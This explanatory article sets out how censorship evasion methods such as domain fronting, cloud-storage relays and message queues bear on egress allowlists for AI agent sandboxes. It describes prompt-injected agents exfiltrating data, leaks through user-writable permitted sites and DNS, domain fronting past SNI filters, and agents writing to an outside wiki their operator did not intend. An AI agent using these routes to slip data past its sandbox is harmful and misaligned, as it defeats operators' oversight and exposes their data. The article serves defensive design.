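# What internet censorship evasion teaches about AI agents and egress allowlists

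## What is an egress allowlist, and why compare it with a national firewall?

An egress allowlist is a list of the outside destinations that a computer system may contact, with all others refused. "Egress" means outbound network traffic. A blocklist does the reverse, listing the destinations to refuse and permitting the rest. Network administrators have long used both on servers and office networks, and companies that run AI agents now use allowlists to limit where those agents can connect.

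An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, a shell or a web client. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the loop continues until the task ends. Because the model chooses each action as it goes, the operator (whoever runs the agent and sets its network rules) cannot list in advance everything the agent will do. Operators therefore tend to put agents in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited access to files, the rest of the machine and the network. The allowlist is the part of the sandbox that limits network access.

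National firewalls also filter outbound connections, and they have a much longer record of use and study than agent allowlists. States such as China and Iran have blocked some connections for many years, while well-funded groups have built tools to get past the blocks and researchers have measured what worked.

An agent fixing a bug in a Python program needs the source code, which sits on a code host such as GitHub, and the program's libraries, which it downloads from a package registry (PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript). It also needs to reach the company that serves its model. According to Docker's *Network policies*, the manual for one sandbox product, a strict allowlist without that entry cuts a coding agent off from its own backend. An operator can permit these few places and refuse everything else. How safe that short list is depends on how much of each connection the filter can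 read, and on who else can read and write at the permitted places.

### One request, and what a filter can read of it

To start the download, software in the sandbox asks the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, for the numerical address behind the registry's name, then connects to it. Nearly all web traffic now uses TLS, the standard encryption for web connections, and the two sides begin with a handshake to agree on keys. In the first message of the handshake, the client normally gives the name of the site it wants, in readable text, in a field called the Server Name Indication (SNI). The server needs this name because one address may host many sites, and it has to know which one the client wants before it can answer with the right certificate (Hall, Aaron and colleagues, *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques*, 2023).

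The client then sends the HTTP request inside the encrypted connection. The request has a method (GET to fetch data, POST to submit it), a path that identifies a file or page, a Host header that repeats the site's name, and sometimes a body of data.

| What the filter checks | What it can read | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addresses | The numerical address and port | Which of the sites at that address the client wants |
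| SNI | The site name in the handshake | The method, the path, the data, and the site name inside the encryption |
| Decrypted requests | The whole request | What the receiving service does with it afterwards |

IP addresses make a poor basis for an allowlist because content delivery networks (CDNs) use shared servers that answer for many unrelated websites. Vercel, a cloud hosting company, says it filters by name because a handful of addresses serve thousands of domains. The addresses also change. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on the server-management system Kubernetes, therefore treats address rules as insufficient and requires rules that follow names. Both kinds of rule are in use. Harbor's *Network Policy*, which covers several sandbox providers, records that Beam turns each listed name into addresses before applying the policy, while Vercel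 matches the SNI. The same entry in an operator's list can therefore have different effects depending on which provider enforces it.

A filter that reads SNI can distinguish two sites at the same address without decrypting the traffic, but the client chooses what name to put in that field. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* says that for an ordinary permitted domain, the firewall matches the name and forwards the connection without decrypting it. A program could therefore try domain fronting, which means putting a permitted name in the handshake and requesting a different one inside the encrypted connection. Whether this works depends on the servers at the other end, and Vercel notes that many providers reject mismatched requests.

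Many sandboxes route traffic through a proxy, a separate program that makes connections on the agent's behalf. Docker's proxy decrypts web connections by default, according to its manual. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, explains in its deployment guide that its sandbox proxy does not decrypt them. When the agent connects to an encrypted site, this kind of proxy opens a tunnel whose contents it cannot read or change. To read them, a proxy has to perform TLS termination, which means decrypting the traffic, checking it, and encrypting it again before sending it on. The sandbox must then trust a certificate that the operator supplies. Some programs accept only the site's own certificate and stop working. Docker offers a bypass for these programs, but warns that its proxy cannot detect domain fronting in bypassed traffic.

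Decryption allows much finer rules. GitHub's *Network Permissions* describes how operators of automated workflows can turn on decryption to permit particular paths instead of whole domains. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a proxy for training sandboxes that checks the host, path and method of every request; its machine-learning environments can download published models but not datasets from the same model-sharing company. A proxy can also decrypt traffic without checking its content. Claude Code has an experimental setting that decrypts connections so that the proxy can insert credentials, and Anthropic states that the setting adds no content filtering.

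DNS lookups need their own rule because a query is also outbound traffic. Vercel warns that a policy that lists only address ranges leaves lookups unrestricted, and that code can use them to send data. Its strictest mode blocks lookups along with all other outbound traffic.

A filter can only block traffic that passes through it. GitHub's firewall for its Copilot agent applies to processes the agent starts through its shell tool. It does not cover Model Context Protocol servers, the add-on programs that give an agent more tools. Claude Code's sandbox also covers shell commands, but the built-in web tools follow separate permission rules. Pirch and colleagues want the same egress controls on browsing, messaging, email and shell commands, because an attacker who finds one channel restricted can use another.

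### Why an agent would send data out

GitHub's documentation gives two causes of leaks: malicious instructions, and unexpected behaviour from the agent itself. They make different demands on the receiving end.

Malicious instructions usually arrive by prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text in material an agent reads to make it follow their instructions. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, part of the manual for the coding agent Codex, gives an example. A user asks the agent to fix a reported bug, and the report contains a command presented as a way to reproduce the problem. When the agent runs the command, it sends the message attached to the latest code change to the attacker's server. A strict allowlist blocks that obvious destination because the attacker's server is not on the list. Anthropic makes the same argument for network controls, that they can stop the transfer even when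 the model has been tricked.

The argument holds only while no outsider can collect data at a permitted destination. Registries and code hosts are built for people to publish on. PromptArmor, a security company, points out that anyone with a free account can publish a package on npm, so an injected instruction could direct private data to a package that the attacker can read. If the operator has allowed npm, that data goes to a permitted destination.

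An agent that leaks data in pursuit of its own goal does not need an outsider waiting to receive it. If the filter blocks something that would help with the task, any permitted service that stores text or acts on a request may be useful to the agent. The service does not have to be secret or controlled by an attacker. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) reconstructs one episode in which agents wrote to an outside wiki that their operator had not meant them to use.

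This changes how useful a given defence is. Vercel and Docker both keep passwords and access keys outside the sandbox and add them to requests at the proxy, so code inside cannot steal them. This protects well against theft but does little to stop an agent from misusing the access they provide. Anthropic therefore separately tells operators to make sure an agent with broad rights on a permitted domain cannot use them to exfiltrate data (move it out without permission). Pirch and colleagues disregard motive and treat the model as completely untrusted, just as an operating system should stay secure whatever its user does. They also want filtering inside permitted services, for example to limit which accounts an agent may contact on a messaging platform.

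### What vendors promise and what they document

Codex's agent has no network access by default. In the cloud version, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a setup phase can go online to install what the task needs, and OpenAI removes stored secrets before the agent starts. An operator who turns on access for the agent chooses among an empty list, a preset of common dependencies, and the whole internet. Most of the preset's 71 domains are registries and software projects, but it also includes google.com, microsoft.com and azure.com, which cover far more than code libraries.

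OpenAI also lets operators allow only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which fetch pages or information about them, and block POST and the other methods that submit or change data. This stops ordinary uploads, but data can still leave because even a request for a page carries text that the client chose. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a network policy for the company's own staff that permits expected destinations, blocks some unwanted ones, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

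Docker warns more bluntly in *Network policies* that allowing a domain as broad as github.com allows everything on it, including user-generated content, which agents could use to exfiltrate data. It adds that domain fronting may get past the filter and calls this "inherent to HTTPS proxying". Taken literally, that is too pessimistic, because the proxy described in the same document decrypts connections by default and could be programmed to compare the domain name inside the encrypted request with the one outside it.

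Docker's defaults have also changed. *Network policies* described an experimental version that permitted all public destinations unless a rule blocked them. The manual called this "allowlist mode", though the term usually means the opposite. The newer *Local policy* lists three presets, Open, Balanced and Locked Down. Balanced, the middle option, blocks traffic by default but permits AI providers, package managers, code hosts, container registries and common cloud services, including Microsoft's cloud storage. Docker's current security page says that some default entries are wildcards covering many services beyond AI, and advises users to remove those they don't need.

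Vendors tend to make bolder claims in announcements than in manuals. Vercel introduced its SNI filter with the claim that "a compromised or hallucinated code snippet cannot exfiltrate data", but its manual now describes domain fronting and the lookup problem. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* states, "Sandboxing ensures that even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". In the manual for the same feature, Anthropic calls it "not a complete isolation boundary" and warns about both github.com and domain fronting. The manuals are the better guide because they describe the field that the filter uses to make its decision.

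### Two filters with a common difficulty

The comparison with state censorship is about mechanisms, specifically what a filter can read and what it has to let through. It does not equate people who evade censorship with software that misbehaves.

A filter that blocked all traffic would prevent leaks over the network, but also any work that needs the network. Censors use the term "collateral damage" for the legitimate traffic lost when a filter blocks too much. Hall and colleagues describe how a badly configured SNI block can accidentally block a popular domain, and how some messaging services hid behind domains that a censor would have been reluctant to block.

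Restricted agents fail more tasks, but it is hard to say how much of this is due to the allowlist. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first without restrictions and then under a policy that combined a fixed allowlist, a mostly read-only file system and no administrator rights. Under the policy, all twelve agents succeeded less often, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and became more expensive to run. Seven of the tasks had no solution that the policy permitted. But when GPT-5.6 Luna lost only its administrator rights and kept open network access, its success rate fell from 71.9% to 56.6%. The full policy lowered it only a little further, to 53.9%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the effect of an allowlist alone. Everyday practice is better evidence, because developers add domains to the list as their work requires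 them. A guide from the University of Cambridge tells developers to look up what the sandbox blocked and permit the domain if the project genuinely needs it, and OpenAI offers preset lists because finding the right domains "might take some trial and error".

Both kinds of filter also rely on partial information about traffic, often the server name in the SNI field. Lantern, which makes censorship circumvention software, summarizes the 2023 paper *A Worldwide View of Nation-state Internet Censorship* as finding SNI blocking in 41% of 70 countries between June 2020 and May 2021. Vercel's firewall also reads this field. Because operators own the sandbox, they can go further than most censors and decrypt the traffic, but even then an upload to a code host may look exactly like the agent's assigned work.

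Censors have mostly used blocklists, so an operator with an allowlist has an advantage because it blocks unknown destinations by default. That advantage disappears for destinations the agent needs for its work. The operator is then in much the same position as a censor dealing with a popular foreign service. Neither can block the destination without real loss, or tell from its name who will read the data sent there.

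## Why did hiding behind shared CDNs work, and what ended it?

In the mid-2010s, people in several censored countries used domain fronting to reach forbidden sites through connections that looked like visits to Google, Amazon or Microsoft. The technique depended on CDNs and similar shared hosting. Its developers published how it worked, yet for years few censors managed to stop it. In 2018 Google and Amazon changed their own servers, and many of the tools that used domain fronting had to move elsewhere or drop it. An operator who lets an AI agent reach one site on a shared CDN depends on the same kind of server, so it matters who was able to stop domain fronting and why they did.

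### What a block costs the censor

Fifield, Lan and colleagues (2015), in *Blocking-resistant communication through domain fronting*, describe the dilemma that protected the technique. A censor that cannot tell fronted traffic from ordinary traffic to the same domain must allow both or block both. Blocking both causes collateral damage, which the evader bets the censor will not accept.

David Fifield, who named domain fronting and wrote one of the main tools that used it, later made the idea more exact. In *Threat modeling and circumvention of Internet censorship* (2017), he counts only the harm that the censor itself feels. A block that cuts off a hundred unrelated foreign sites does the censor little harm if nobody in the country reads them. It does a lot of harm if officials need those sites for their jobs, or if someone in the censorship bureau is likely to get fired over it.

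The argument fits in one inequality. Let *H* be the harm to the censor from losing all the legitimate traffic to a domain, and *V* the value it places on stopping the evasive traffic there. If it can only block the whole domain or leave it alone, it blocks when

*V* > *H*

Suppose people make 1,000,000 ordinary visits a day to a shared domain, each worth 1 unit to the censor. Evaders make another 2,000 visits, and stopping each one is worth 100 units. Then *V* is 200,000 and *H* is 1,000,000, so the censor leaves the domain alone. If a domestic company then launches a rival service that replaces nine tenths of the ordinary visits' value, *H* falls to 100,000. That is less than *V*, so the censor blocks the domain, even though the evasion tool has not changed.

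A censor does better if it can partly separate the two kinds of traffic. If its filter catches a share *r* of the evasive visits and wrongly flags a share *f* of the ordinary ones (the false positive rate), it blocks when *rV* > *fH*. A good disguise lowers *r* or raises *f*, and a popular host raises *H*. The evader needs both because, as Fifield points out, a perfect imitation is useless if the censor doesn't mind blocking the thing it imitates. Evaders who can quickly move to another host also lower *r*, because a block then stops few evasive visits but does just as much harm to ordinary ones.

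Nobody has good values for these quantities. Fifield left it to future researchers to estimate in dollars what blocking costs a censor. The closest figure in the thesis is an estimate that 81 internet shutdowns in 19 countries during 2015 and 2016 cost $2.4 billion in lost economic output. Governments ordered those shutdowns anyway, so either they valued the silence more than the lost output or the people who gave the orders did not bear the cost. Fifield also warns that censors act impulsively and make mistakes. The inequality is useful mainly for showing what would have to change before a censor blocks something.

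### Two names, one of them hidden

In a fronted connection, the DNS lookup and the SNI contain the readable name of a site the censor permits, while the encrypted Host header contains the name of the site the user wants.

Fifield calls it something of an accident that the SNI and the Host header both exist. The Host header came first, and the designers of TLS later added the SNI, a second copy of the site's name that is sent unencrypted. Many CDNs used the SNI only to set up the encrypted connection, then delivered the request to whichever site the Host header named.

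The censor reads only the outer name, and the site used as cover may never receive the request. The CDN can read both names because it has to decrypt the request to deliver it.

A CDN delivers only to its own customers, so the developers of an evasion tool had to open an account and pay for the traffic. They put a relay behind the CDN to forward traffic to any destination. Likewise, an AI agent could use a mismatched request only to reach a site on the same CDN as the permitted site, and only if that CDN allows the mismatch.

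Unlike most evasion tools, fronting also needed no secrets. Tor, a network of volunteer-run servers that hides who is talking to whom, had long given out the addresses of private relays a few at a time, and Chinese censors had collected and blocked them. With fronting, the censor could know the CDN's addresses, the relay's address and that some traffic was evasive, and still face the same choice.

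### What it carried, and who paid

Fifield announced the Tor version, meek, in January 2014. It had about 50 users until October, when Tor Browser included it in a stable release, and 500 within a week of that. After Fifield fixed a performance fault in April 2015, the number of simultaneous users rose from 2,000 to 6,000 in two weeks. It briefly reached 15,000 in early 2016 and settled at around 10,000. Two other circumvention tools, Psiphon and Lantern, also used fronting. Fifield and colleagues reported in their 2015 paper that the three tools together connected thousands of users a day and carried many terabytes a month.

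The bills grew faster than the number of users. The figures for 2014 to 2016 come from Fifield's thesis, and the later ones come from *Summary of meek's costs, March 2018* (Rabbani, 2018), written for the company that had taken over the payments.

| Period | Google | Amazon | Microsoft | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | $601 | $918 | $0 | $1,519 |
| 2015 | $8,007 | $8,147 | $1,293 | $17,446 |
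| 2016 | $4,532 | $14,249 | $7,360 | $26,141 |
| 2017 | none | $30,146 | $30,590 | $60,736 |
| January to March 2018 | none | $27,815 | $4,511, without March | $32,326 |

That makes about $138,000 in just over four years. The 2016 figure works out to very roughly three dollars a year per simultaneous user. That is cheap for one user, but the total was hard for a volunteer project to sustain. Google contributed $500 a month for a time and Microsoft gave a research grant, but when the money fell short, Fifield slowed the service so that fewer people would use it. As a result, the user count stayed fairly flat from May 2015 to the end of that year, a period in which lack of money limited meek more than censorship did.

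The bet worked best for Signal, an encrypted messaging app. *A letter from Amazon* (moxie0, 2018) gives Signal's account. After Egypt, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates blocked the app, Signal sent its traffic in those countries through Google App Engine, a hosting service, so that it appeared to be going to google.com. To block Signal again, the four governments would have had to block google.com. None did so in a year and a half, and users had nothing to configure.

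Signal could not do the same in Iran. Requests got past the Iranian filters, but Google refused them because of how it interpreted American sanctions law. Google was therefore deciding where fronting worked long before it ended the practice.

### Some censors did pay

China blocked all Google services in June 2014, soon after meek's first version began running on Google. Fifield had thought that no censor could keep up such a damaging block for long, and later wrote that "that belief was wrong". In his thesis, he says that China was more likely reacting to Google's encryption of web searches, which would have defeated its keyword filter, than to meek. After the block, meek needed other hosts to work in China, and Fifield added Amazon and Microsoft.

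In January 2016 China's firewall blocked a Microsoft CDN server by its IP address, which made thousands of unrelated domain names unreachable along with meek. The block lasted about four days and ended when the server's address changed. Fifield knew of no other case like it.

Makers of commercial firewalls found a way to block meek while disrupting less other traffic. In May 2016 a Tor user reported that the firewall company Cyberoam had begun to block meek. Tests showed that its product blocked a connection only if it had both one of three site names that meek used as cover and the handshake of one version of Firefox, which meek imitated. That version was a year old and made up 0.38% of desktop browsers. If *f* in the earlier example is 0.38%, the censor loses 3,800 units by blocking instead of 1,000,000, and even a modest dislike of evasion justifies the block.

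Kazakhstan may have managed something similar. An anonymous collaborator told Fifield that the country had blocked meek since October 2016 or earlier. Fifield did not confirm the report independently, and at the end of 2017 he knew of no other country that had blocked it. Fronting was still working well at the start of 2018. In China, the number of meek users had roughly doubled in late 2017, while the authorities were disrupting several other tools.

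### April 2018

According to moxie0, several policy organisations pressed Google in early 2018 to let fronted traffic through from Iran, and the effort backfired. Google's leaders learned more about fronting and began to discuss whether they wanted to provide cover for sites that entire countries wished to block. A month later, Google gave Signal 30 days' notice that fronting would stop working. Tor developers noticed the change on 13 April, as CircleID (2018) reported. These dates don't fit Russian pressure as the reason for Google's decision. Publicly, a Google spokesperson told Gizmodo that fronting had "never been a supported feature" and had worked only because of a quirk in Google's software, which a planned update had removed.

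Three days after the Tor developers noticed, Russia's media regulator, Roskomnadzor, began enforcing a court-ordered ban on the messaging app Telegram, which had refused to give the security services access to users' encrypted messages. Telegram moved its traffic onto rented addresses in Amazon's and Google's clouds. *Russian internet disrupted by war with Telegram, Facebook, Amazon and Google warned* (bne IntelliNews, 2018) reports that each user who connected received a fresh cloud address, which Roskomnadzor then tried to block. Unlike fronting, this method required no second name inside the encryption, but it also depended on the censor not blocking large parts of a cloud service that its own country used.

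Roskomnadzor first blocked Telegram's own addresses, then hundreds of thousands at Amazon, and then more than a million at Google. Meduza (2018), a Russian news site, put the total at almost 16 million on 17 April. Nine days later it was nearly 18 million, according to The Moscow Times' *Amazon, Google Still Uncooperative in Telegram Ban, Says Russian Regulator* (2018). Roskomnadzor blocked many of these addresses in bulk. Fortune's *How Telegram Is Trying to Dodge Russia's Service Ban* (2018) reported that it had blocked 18 whole sub-networks belonging to Amazon and Google.

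Vasilyeva and Ebel reported in *Russia takes heavy hand to internet to block messaging app* (2018) that Roskomnadzor's head acknowledged that millions of the blocked addresses had nothing to do with Telegram. Tanya Lokshina, writing from Moscow in Human Rights Watch's *Russia’s Internet War and its Collateral Damage* (2018), described a weekend when Google Search, Amazon and an airline's check-in page were down. Meduza's *The damage done* (2018) listed dozens of affected services, including cinema ticketing and a dentist's scanner. Roskomnadzor denied that its blocks had caused these failures, and Meduza said it could not trace each one to the blocks, though the outages had started after the crackdown began.

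Telegram meanwhile still worked for many people in Russia. In terms of the inequality, the regulator accepted a very large *H* and got only a small *r*, because Telegram could change addresses faster than the regulator could block them. Those address changes saved the app that month, since the prospect of collateral damage did not deter the regulator. In February 2026, The Moscow Times was again reporting on a Russian decision to ban Telegram.

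Roskomnadzor also contacted the companies directly. On 26 April it complained that contacting Amazon had brought no positive results, "perhaps for political reasons". It had reason to hope for cooperation, because Amazon and Google had given in over Zello, an app that Russian truckers used to organise protests, and asked it to leave their services, according to The Daily Beast's *Google Just Made Things a Lot Easier for Censors*.

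The next day Amazon announced that it would end fronting on CloudFront, its CDN. Despite the timing, this would have done little for Roskomnadzor, because a check for mismatched names doesn't stop an app that keeps renting new addresses. A more direct trigger was Signal, which had lost Google as a host and was preparing to switch to CloudFront, using a popular Amazon-owned domain as cover. Signal develops its software in public, and Amazon's staff learned of the change from a post on a programmers' forum. The head of CloudFront wrote to Signal and threatened to suspend its account. Signal disputed that it was breaking the terms of service, but both companies were now closed to it. moxie0 judged fronting largely unworkable in the countries where the app had used it, and the censors there had got what they wanted just by waiting.

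Other tools had alternatives to Google. Psiphon said in *Why You Don’t Need Google’s Domain Fronting* (2018) that it had never relied on Google for domain fronting. Tor moved meek to Microsoft's Azure cloud, though the Tor Project warned in *Domain Fronting Is Critical to the Open Web* that Azure was also expected to stop allowing the technique soon.

### Why the companies wanted it gone

Amazon's public reason, given by its cloud division in *Enhanced Domain Protections for Amazon CloudFront Requests*, was that tools "including malware" used fronting to get around network restrictions, and that no customer wants a stranger hiding behind its domain. The record supports this. Google had suspended meek's account in May 2016 without telling Fifield what the violation was. Fifield eventually learned that APT29, a hacking group also known as Cozy Bear, had been sending commands to its malware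 through meek's public relay, which it could use without a Google account of its own.

Publicity and fear of reprisal mattered too. Cloudflare, another large CDN, ended fronting in 2015, a few weeks after the *Wall Street Journal* described cloud companies caught between censors and circumventors and quoted Cloudflare's chief executive. In those weeks GreatFire, an anti-censorship group the article also mentioned, suffered a large network attack from China. Signal's account of Google's internal discussion fits this pattern, but Signal was a disappointed customer, and neither Google's statement nor Amazon's mentioned Russia.

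These companies faced their own version of the censor's inequality, but their choice was easier. The technique brought a CDN some goodwill and a few thousand dollars a month from meek, but it also brought customer complaints, malware on its network and the risk that a whole country would block it, as Russia had just demonstrated. And because the CDN could read both names, it could remove fronted traffic without giving up the rest.

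Even so, it was harder than Amazon had expected, because innocent browsing can also produce mismatched names. A browser may reuse an existing connection to fetch something from a related site that shares the same certificate, and a rule against every mismatch would break those visits. *Continually Enhancing Domain Security on Amazon CloudFront*, which AWS published a year after the first announcement, describes the test Amazon settled on. CloudFront checks whether the customer account that owns the certificate on the connection also owns the site named in the request. If the accounts differ, it refuses the request and returns an error that lets the client try to reconnect properly. An operator's own decrypting proxy could read both names too, but it couldn't run this test without Amazon's customer records.

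Microsoft took much longer than the Tor Project had feared. *Measuring CDNs susceptible to Domain Fronting* (Subramani, Perdisci and Skafidas, 2023) dates Microsoft's change to November 2022, more than four years after the other two. The Microsoft notice it cites covers only "newly created customer resources", so the new rule did not automatically apply to existing resources at that point.

### Where fronting survived

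Subramani and colleagues tested CDNs in 2023 and found that much of the industry had not ended domain fronting, although the evidence above suggests that these companies stopped it when censors could not.

They used ten days of DNS records to identify which sites used which CDN, then looked for files, such as images and scripts, that they could request from each CDN. They found usable files at 30 CDNs. For each test, they fetched a file normally, then requested it again with an unrelated site's name on the outside. A test counted as a success if the second request returned an identical file and the unrelated site had no copy of its own. They excluded pairs of sites that shared a certificate or a parent domain, since a CDN might permit those on purpose.

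Fronting worked at 22 of the 30 CDNs, and at 16 of those 22 it worked for every domain tried. CloudFront and Cloudflare blocked it every time, consistent with their public statements. It worked for every domain tested at Fastly and for 13 of 25 at Akamai. Akamai's failed attempts had reached different servers from the successful ones, so the company seemed to have blocked fronting on only part of its network. The researchers suspect that some CDNs decrypt a connection on one machine and choose the destination site on another, so comparing the two names would take extra work. Fastly told them it already knew about the problem, had begun to prevent fronting by default in its newer services, and handled other cases one by one. Fastly's 2023 result may therefore be out of date.

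Cisco researchers Anderson and McGrew (2023) found in *Assessing and Exploiting Domain Name Misinformation* that cloud providers' support for connections that misstate the server's name was more common than people had believed. They considered this a serious problem for security systems that trust domain names.

Counting CDNs makes fronting look more widely available than it was, because CloudFront alone served 63% of the domains that Subramani and colleagues found. They also had five or fewer testable domains at a few of the smaller CDNs. The objection is still a good one, but how much it matters depends on what someone wants to send. A public service like meek needed a host that would carry terabytes for years, whose loss would hurt a censor, and that would not cancel the account. The 2018 decisions removed two of the best candidates. A program that only has to send out a small file needs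 only one CDN that allows fronting and serves a permitted site.

Malware authors kept using fronting for that sort of job. Subramani and colleagues cite a 2021 BlackBerry report which found that about 3.5% of installations of Cobalt Strike, an intrusion tool popular with criminals, were set up to use it. Some later circumvention tools also need only a little fronted traffic. Snowflake, a Tor tool, uses fronting only to match a user with a volunteer's proxy, which then carries most of the data.

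If an operator's filter reads only the SNI, the strength of an allowlist entry therefore depends partly on a CDN the operator may have no contract with. The Akamai result means that even an operator who knew which CDN served a site could not have told from that whether the site was safe to permit. The 2023 measurements support Vercel's and Docker's warnings about fronting.

### Encrypting the name itself

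After Google and Amazon stopped domain fronting, some privacy advocates argued that it had never been worth defending. Muffett (2018), in *US congress wrote a letter to Google and Amazon on domain fronting*, urged campaigners to drop it quietly and pursue encrypted SNI. Fronting worked only because the server name in SNI was readable, and in everyday use that name was mostly useful to people who filter traffic, so hiding it for everyone seemed better.

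Encrypted SNI and its successor, Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), hide the site name with the hosting company's consent. The company publishes an encryption key in the DNS. The browser uses the key to encrypt the real site name in its first message, and puts a general name belonging to the company in the usual readable place. A filter on the path can tell which company the user is contacting, but not which of its sites. This removes Amazon's main complaint about domain fronting, which was that it used other customers' domains as cover without their permission.

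This time a large intermediary supported the evaders, and the censors had to block the connections themselves. China's firewall began dropping connections with encrypted SNI in the summer of 2020, when hardly any sites depended on it. Russia began blocking ECH connections to Cloudflare in November 2024, after Cloudflare had turned the feature on for many of its customers. The Russian authorities also advised site owners to turn it off.

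The collateral damage model explains why blocking connections with encrypted names was easier than blocking fronting. A fronted connection looked like any other visit to a popular site. A connection with an encrypted name carries a visible marker, so a censor can block only those connections. A site owner who wants to stay reachable can switch the feature off, which further reduces the collateral damage. That could change if nearly every site used ECH and browsers refused to connect without it, because the marker would then appear on all the traffic a censor wants to keep.

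An egress allowlist starts from a stronger position than either government did. The SNI of an ECH connection contains the hosting company's general name, and a filter that reads the SNI refuses the connection unless the operator has allowed that name.

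## What happened when evaders used cloud storage and other services that anyone can write to?

Domain fronting relied on a misleading site name. The CDNs that ended it compared that name with the one inside the encryption. Other evaders have used permitted services without hiding which service they were contacting. One person leaves data in a storage account, a message queue or a code repository, and another collects it, so the two never connect to each other. A filter on the first person's network can read only the name of the service, and that name is correct, so comparing names doesn't expose the exchange.

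The method needs a user-writable platform, meaning a service where outsiders can store or post content. The censor must also leave the platform open, and the provider must tolerate this use.

### GitHub in China

By 2013 GitHub encrypted all visits to its main site. China's firewall could detect that someone was using GitHub but not which page they had opened, so it could only block all of GitHub or none of it.

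China tried blocking all of GitHub in January 2013, according to the day-by-day log in GreatFire's *GitHub blocked in China* (2013). On 18 January the firewall began breaking connections to GitHub's subdomains, and a day later it also blocked unencrypted requests for the main site. People who typed the secure address could still get in. On 21 January the firewall started giving false answers to DNS lookups for the whole site, which cut off most users. GitHub was accessible again two days later.

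GreatFire could only guess why the block began. One theory involved a browser add-on that helped people buy scarce rail tickets for the new year holiday and loaded files from GitHub. On the day the block started, the industry ministry ordered browser makers to remove such add-ons.

The reason for the reversal is clearer, though the evidence is circumstantial. Chinese developers protested loudly, and many needed GitHub for work. China was its fourth largest source of visitors, according to The Next Web's *GitHub partially unblocked in China following public outcry from local developers* (2013). *Netizen Report* (Abramson, Khine and colleagues, 2013) quotes Kai-Fu Lee, the founding president of Google China, calling GitHub "the preferable tool for Chinese programmers".

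Three days after the block ended, users in China saw certificate warnings when they opened GitHub. Someone was intercepting the connections with a forged certificate, which would have let them read the pages people visited and perhaps record passwords. The interception stopped after about an hour. GreatFire based its account, *China, GitHub and the man-in-the-middle*, on captures from users because it had no measurements of its own. The interceptor was attempting the TLS termination that an operator can perform in its own sandbox, but lacked a certificate that the browsers trusted.

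In March 2015, a denial-of-service attack, a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a server, hit servers that GreatFire rented and then two GitHub pages that it ran. Citizen Lab's *China's Great Cannon* (2015) traced the flood to equipment on the same network links as China's national firewall. When people outside China loaded pages that used scripts from the search company Baidu, the equipment answered about 1.75% of the script requests itself, with code that made the visitor's browser join the attack. Citizen Lab attributed the system to the Chinese government because it sat beside the firewall at two internet providers and its packets had the same odd numbering as the firewall's. Chinese officials deflected questions about it.

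The attacks lasted five days, according to the Open Technology Fund, which supported GreatFire. Fortune (2015) reported GitHub's conclusion that the attackers wanted it to remove "a specific class of content". The censor could not block individual pages and was unwilling to block all of GitHub. If GitHub was right, the attacks were an attempt to make it delete the pages.

GitHub was protected because so many Chinese programmers needed it. GreatFire notes that China had blocked the file-sharing service Dropbox in 2010, so encryption alone was not enough protection.

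### All of a user's traffic through a storage account

In *CloudTransport* (2014), Brubaker, Houmansadr and Shmatikov started from China's tolerance of GitHub and Amazon's cloud. In their system, the user opens a storage account with a foreign provider and gives a volunteer's server, called a bridge, limited access to it. The user's software writes outgoing traffic to the account as files. The bridge collects the files, contacts the real destination and writes the replies back to the account. Since users never connect to the bridge directly, a censor gains little by learning its address.

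CloudTransport reports tests with one user and one bridge 2,400 kilometres apart, and leaves a realistic large-scale trial to future work. On the front pages of 30 popular websites, the faster of two versions performed about as well as Tor with Obfsproxy, a tool that disguises Tor traffic. Five minutes of streamed video played without a pause after the initial buffering.

Loading a page through Amazon's storage cost between 0.001 and 0.0043 cents, but waiting for data cost much more. Storage services do not usually alert a program when a new file arrives, so both sides had to keep checking for new files, and Amazon charged for each check. The worst-case estimate for the cheaper version was $0.34 a day while idle, as much as loading 34,000 pages.

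Brubaker and colleagues acknowledged that a censor might recognise CloudTransport's traffic statistically, although mistakes would disrupt other programs that used the same storage. A censor that ran its own bridge could try to match the bridge's traffic with a user's. A censor could also put illegal material in users' accounts and then persuade the provider to ban the system.

### A short message that makes contact

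In *Ten Years Gone*, Vines (2024) argued that CloudTransport was wrong to use cloud storage for bulk transfer, and that it was better suited to making first contact. People getting past a censor first have to make contact, for example by asking for the address of a working relay. That takes one message of roughly a kilobyte each way, and a delay of a minute does little harm. Bulk transfer of the pages and videos themselves comes afterwards, and it involves far more data and tolerates much less delay.

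Vines built Skyhook for contact only. The relay's operator owns the storage account, so the user does not need one. With both ends in the eastern United States, a 346-byte request and a 1.3-kilobyte reply took 8 seconds through Amazon's storage in Virginia and 19 seconds through its storage in India. Vines estimated that a dollar would pay for more than 15 million contacts, but this counts only the charge for data leaving storage. At the 2013 prices that Brubaker and colleagues list, a dollar bought 2.5 million file reads, so the true number of contacts per dollar is probably lower, though the cost is still tiny.

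Tor has put a similar method into public use in Snowflake, which connects users to proxies run by volunteers. Snowflake used to match users with proxies only through domain fronting or a Google web cache. *Exploring Amazon SimpleQueue Service (SQS) for Censorship Circumvention* (Pu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a third way, which uses a service that companies rent to pass messages between programs. The user's software leaves a request in a shared queue. Tor's matching server picks it up and replies through a temporary queue created for that user. Each side sends about 1,500 bytes.

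The queue method reached Tor Browser in early 2024. Within a few months it had served more than 14,800 connections from over 20 countries, including China, Iran and Russia. A fault made some early attempts take about three minutes. All customers in an Amazon region reach the queue service at the same address, so Pu and colleagues concluded that a censor would have to block the whole service to stop the method.

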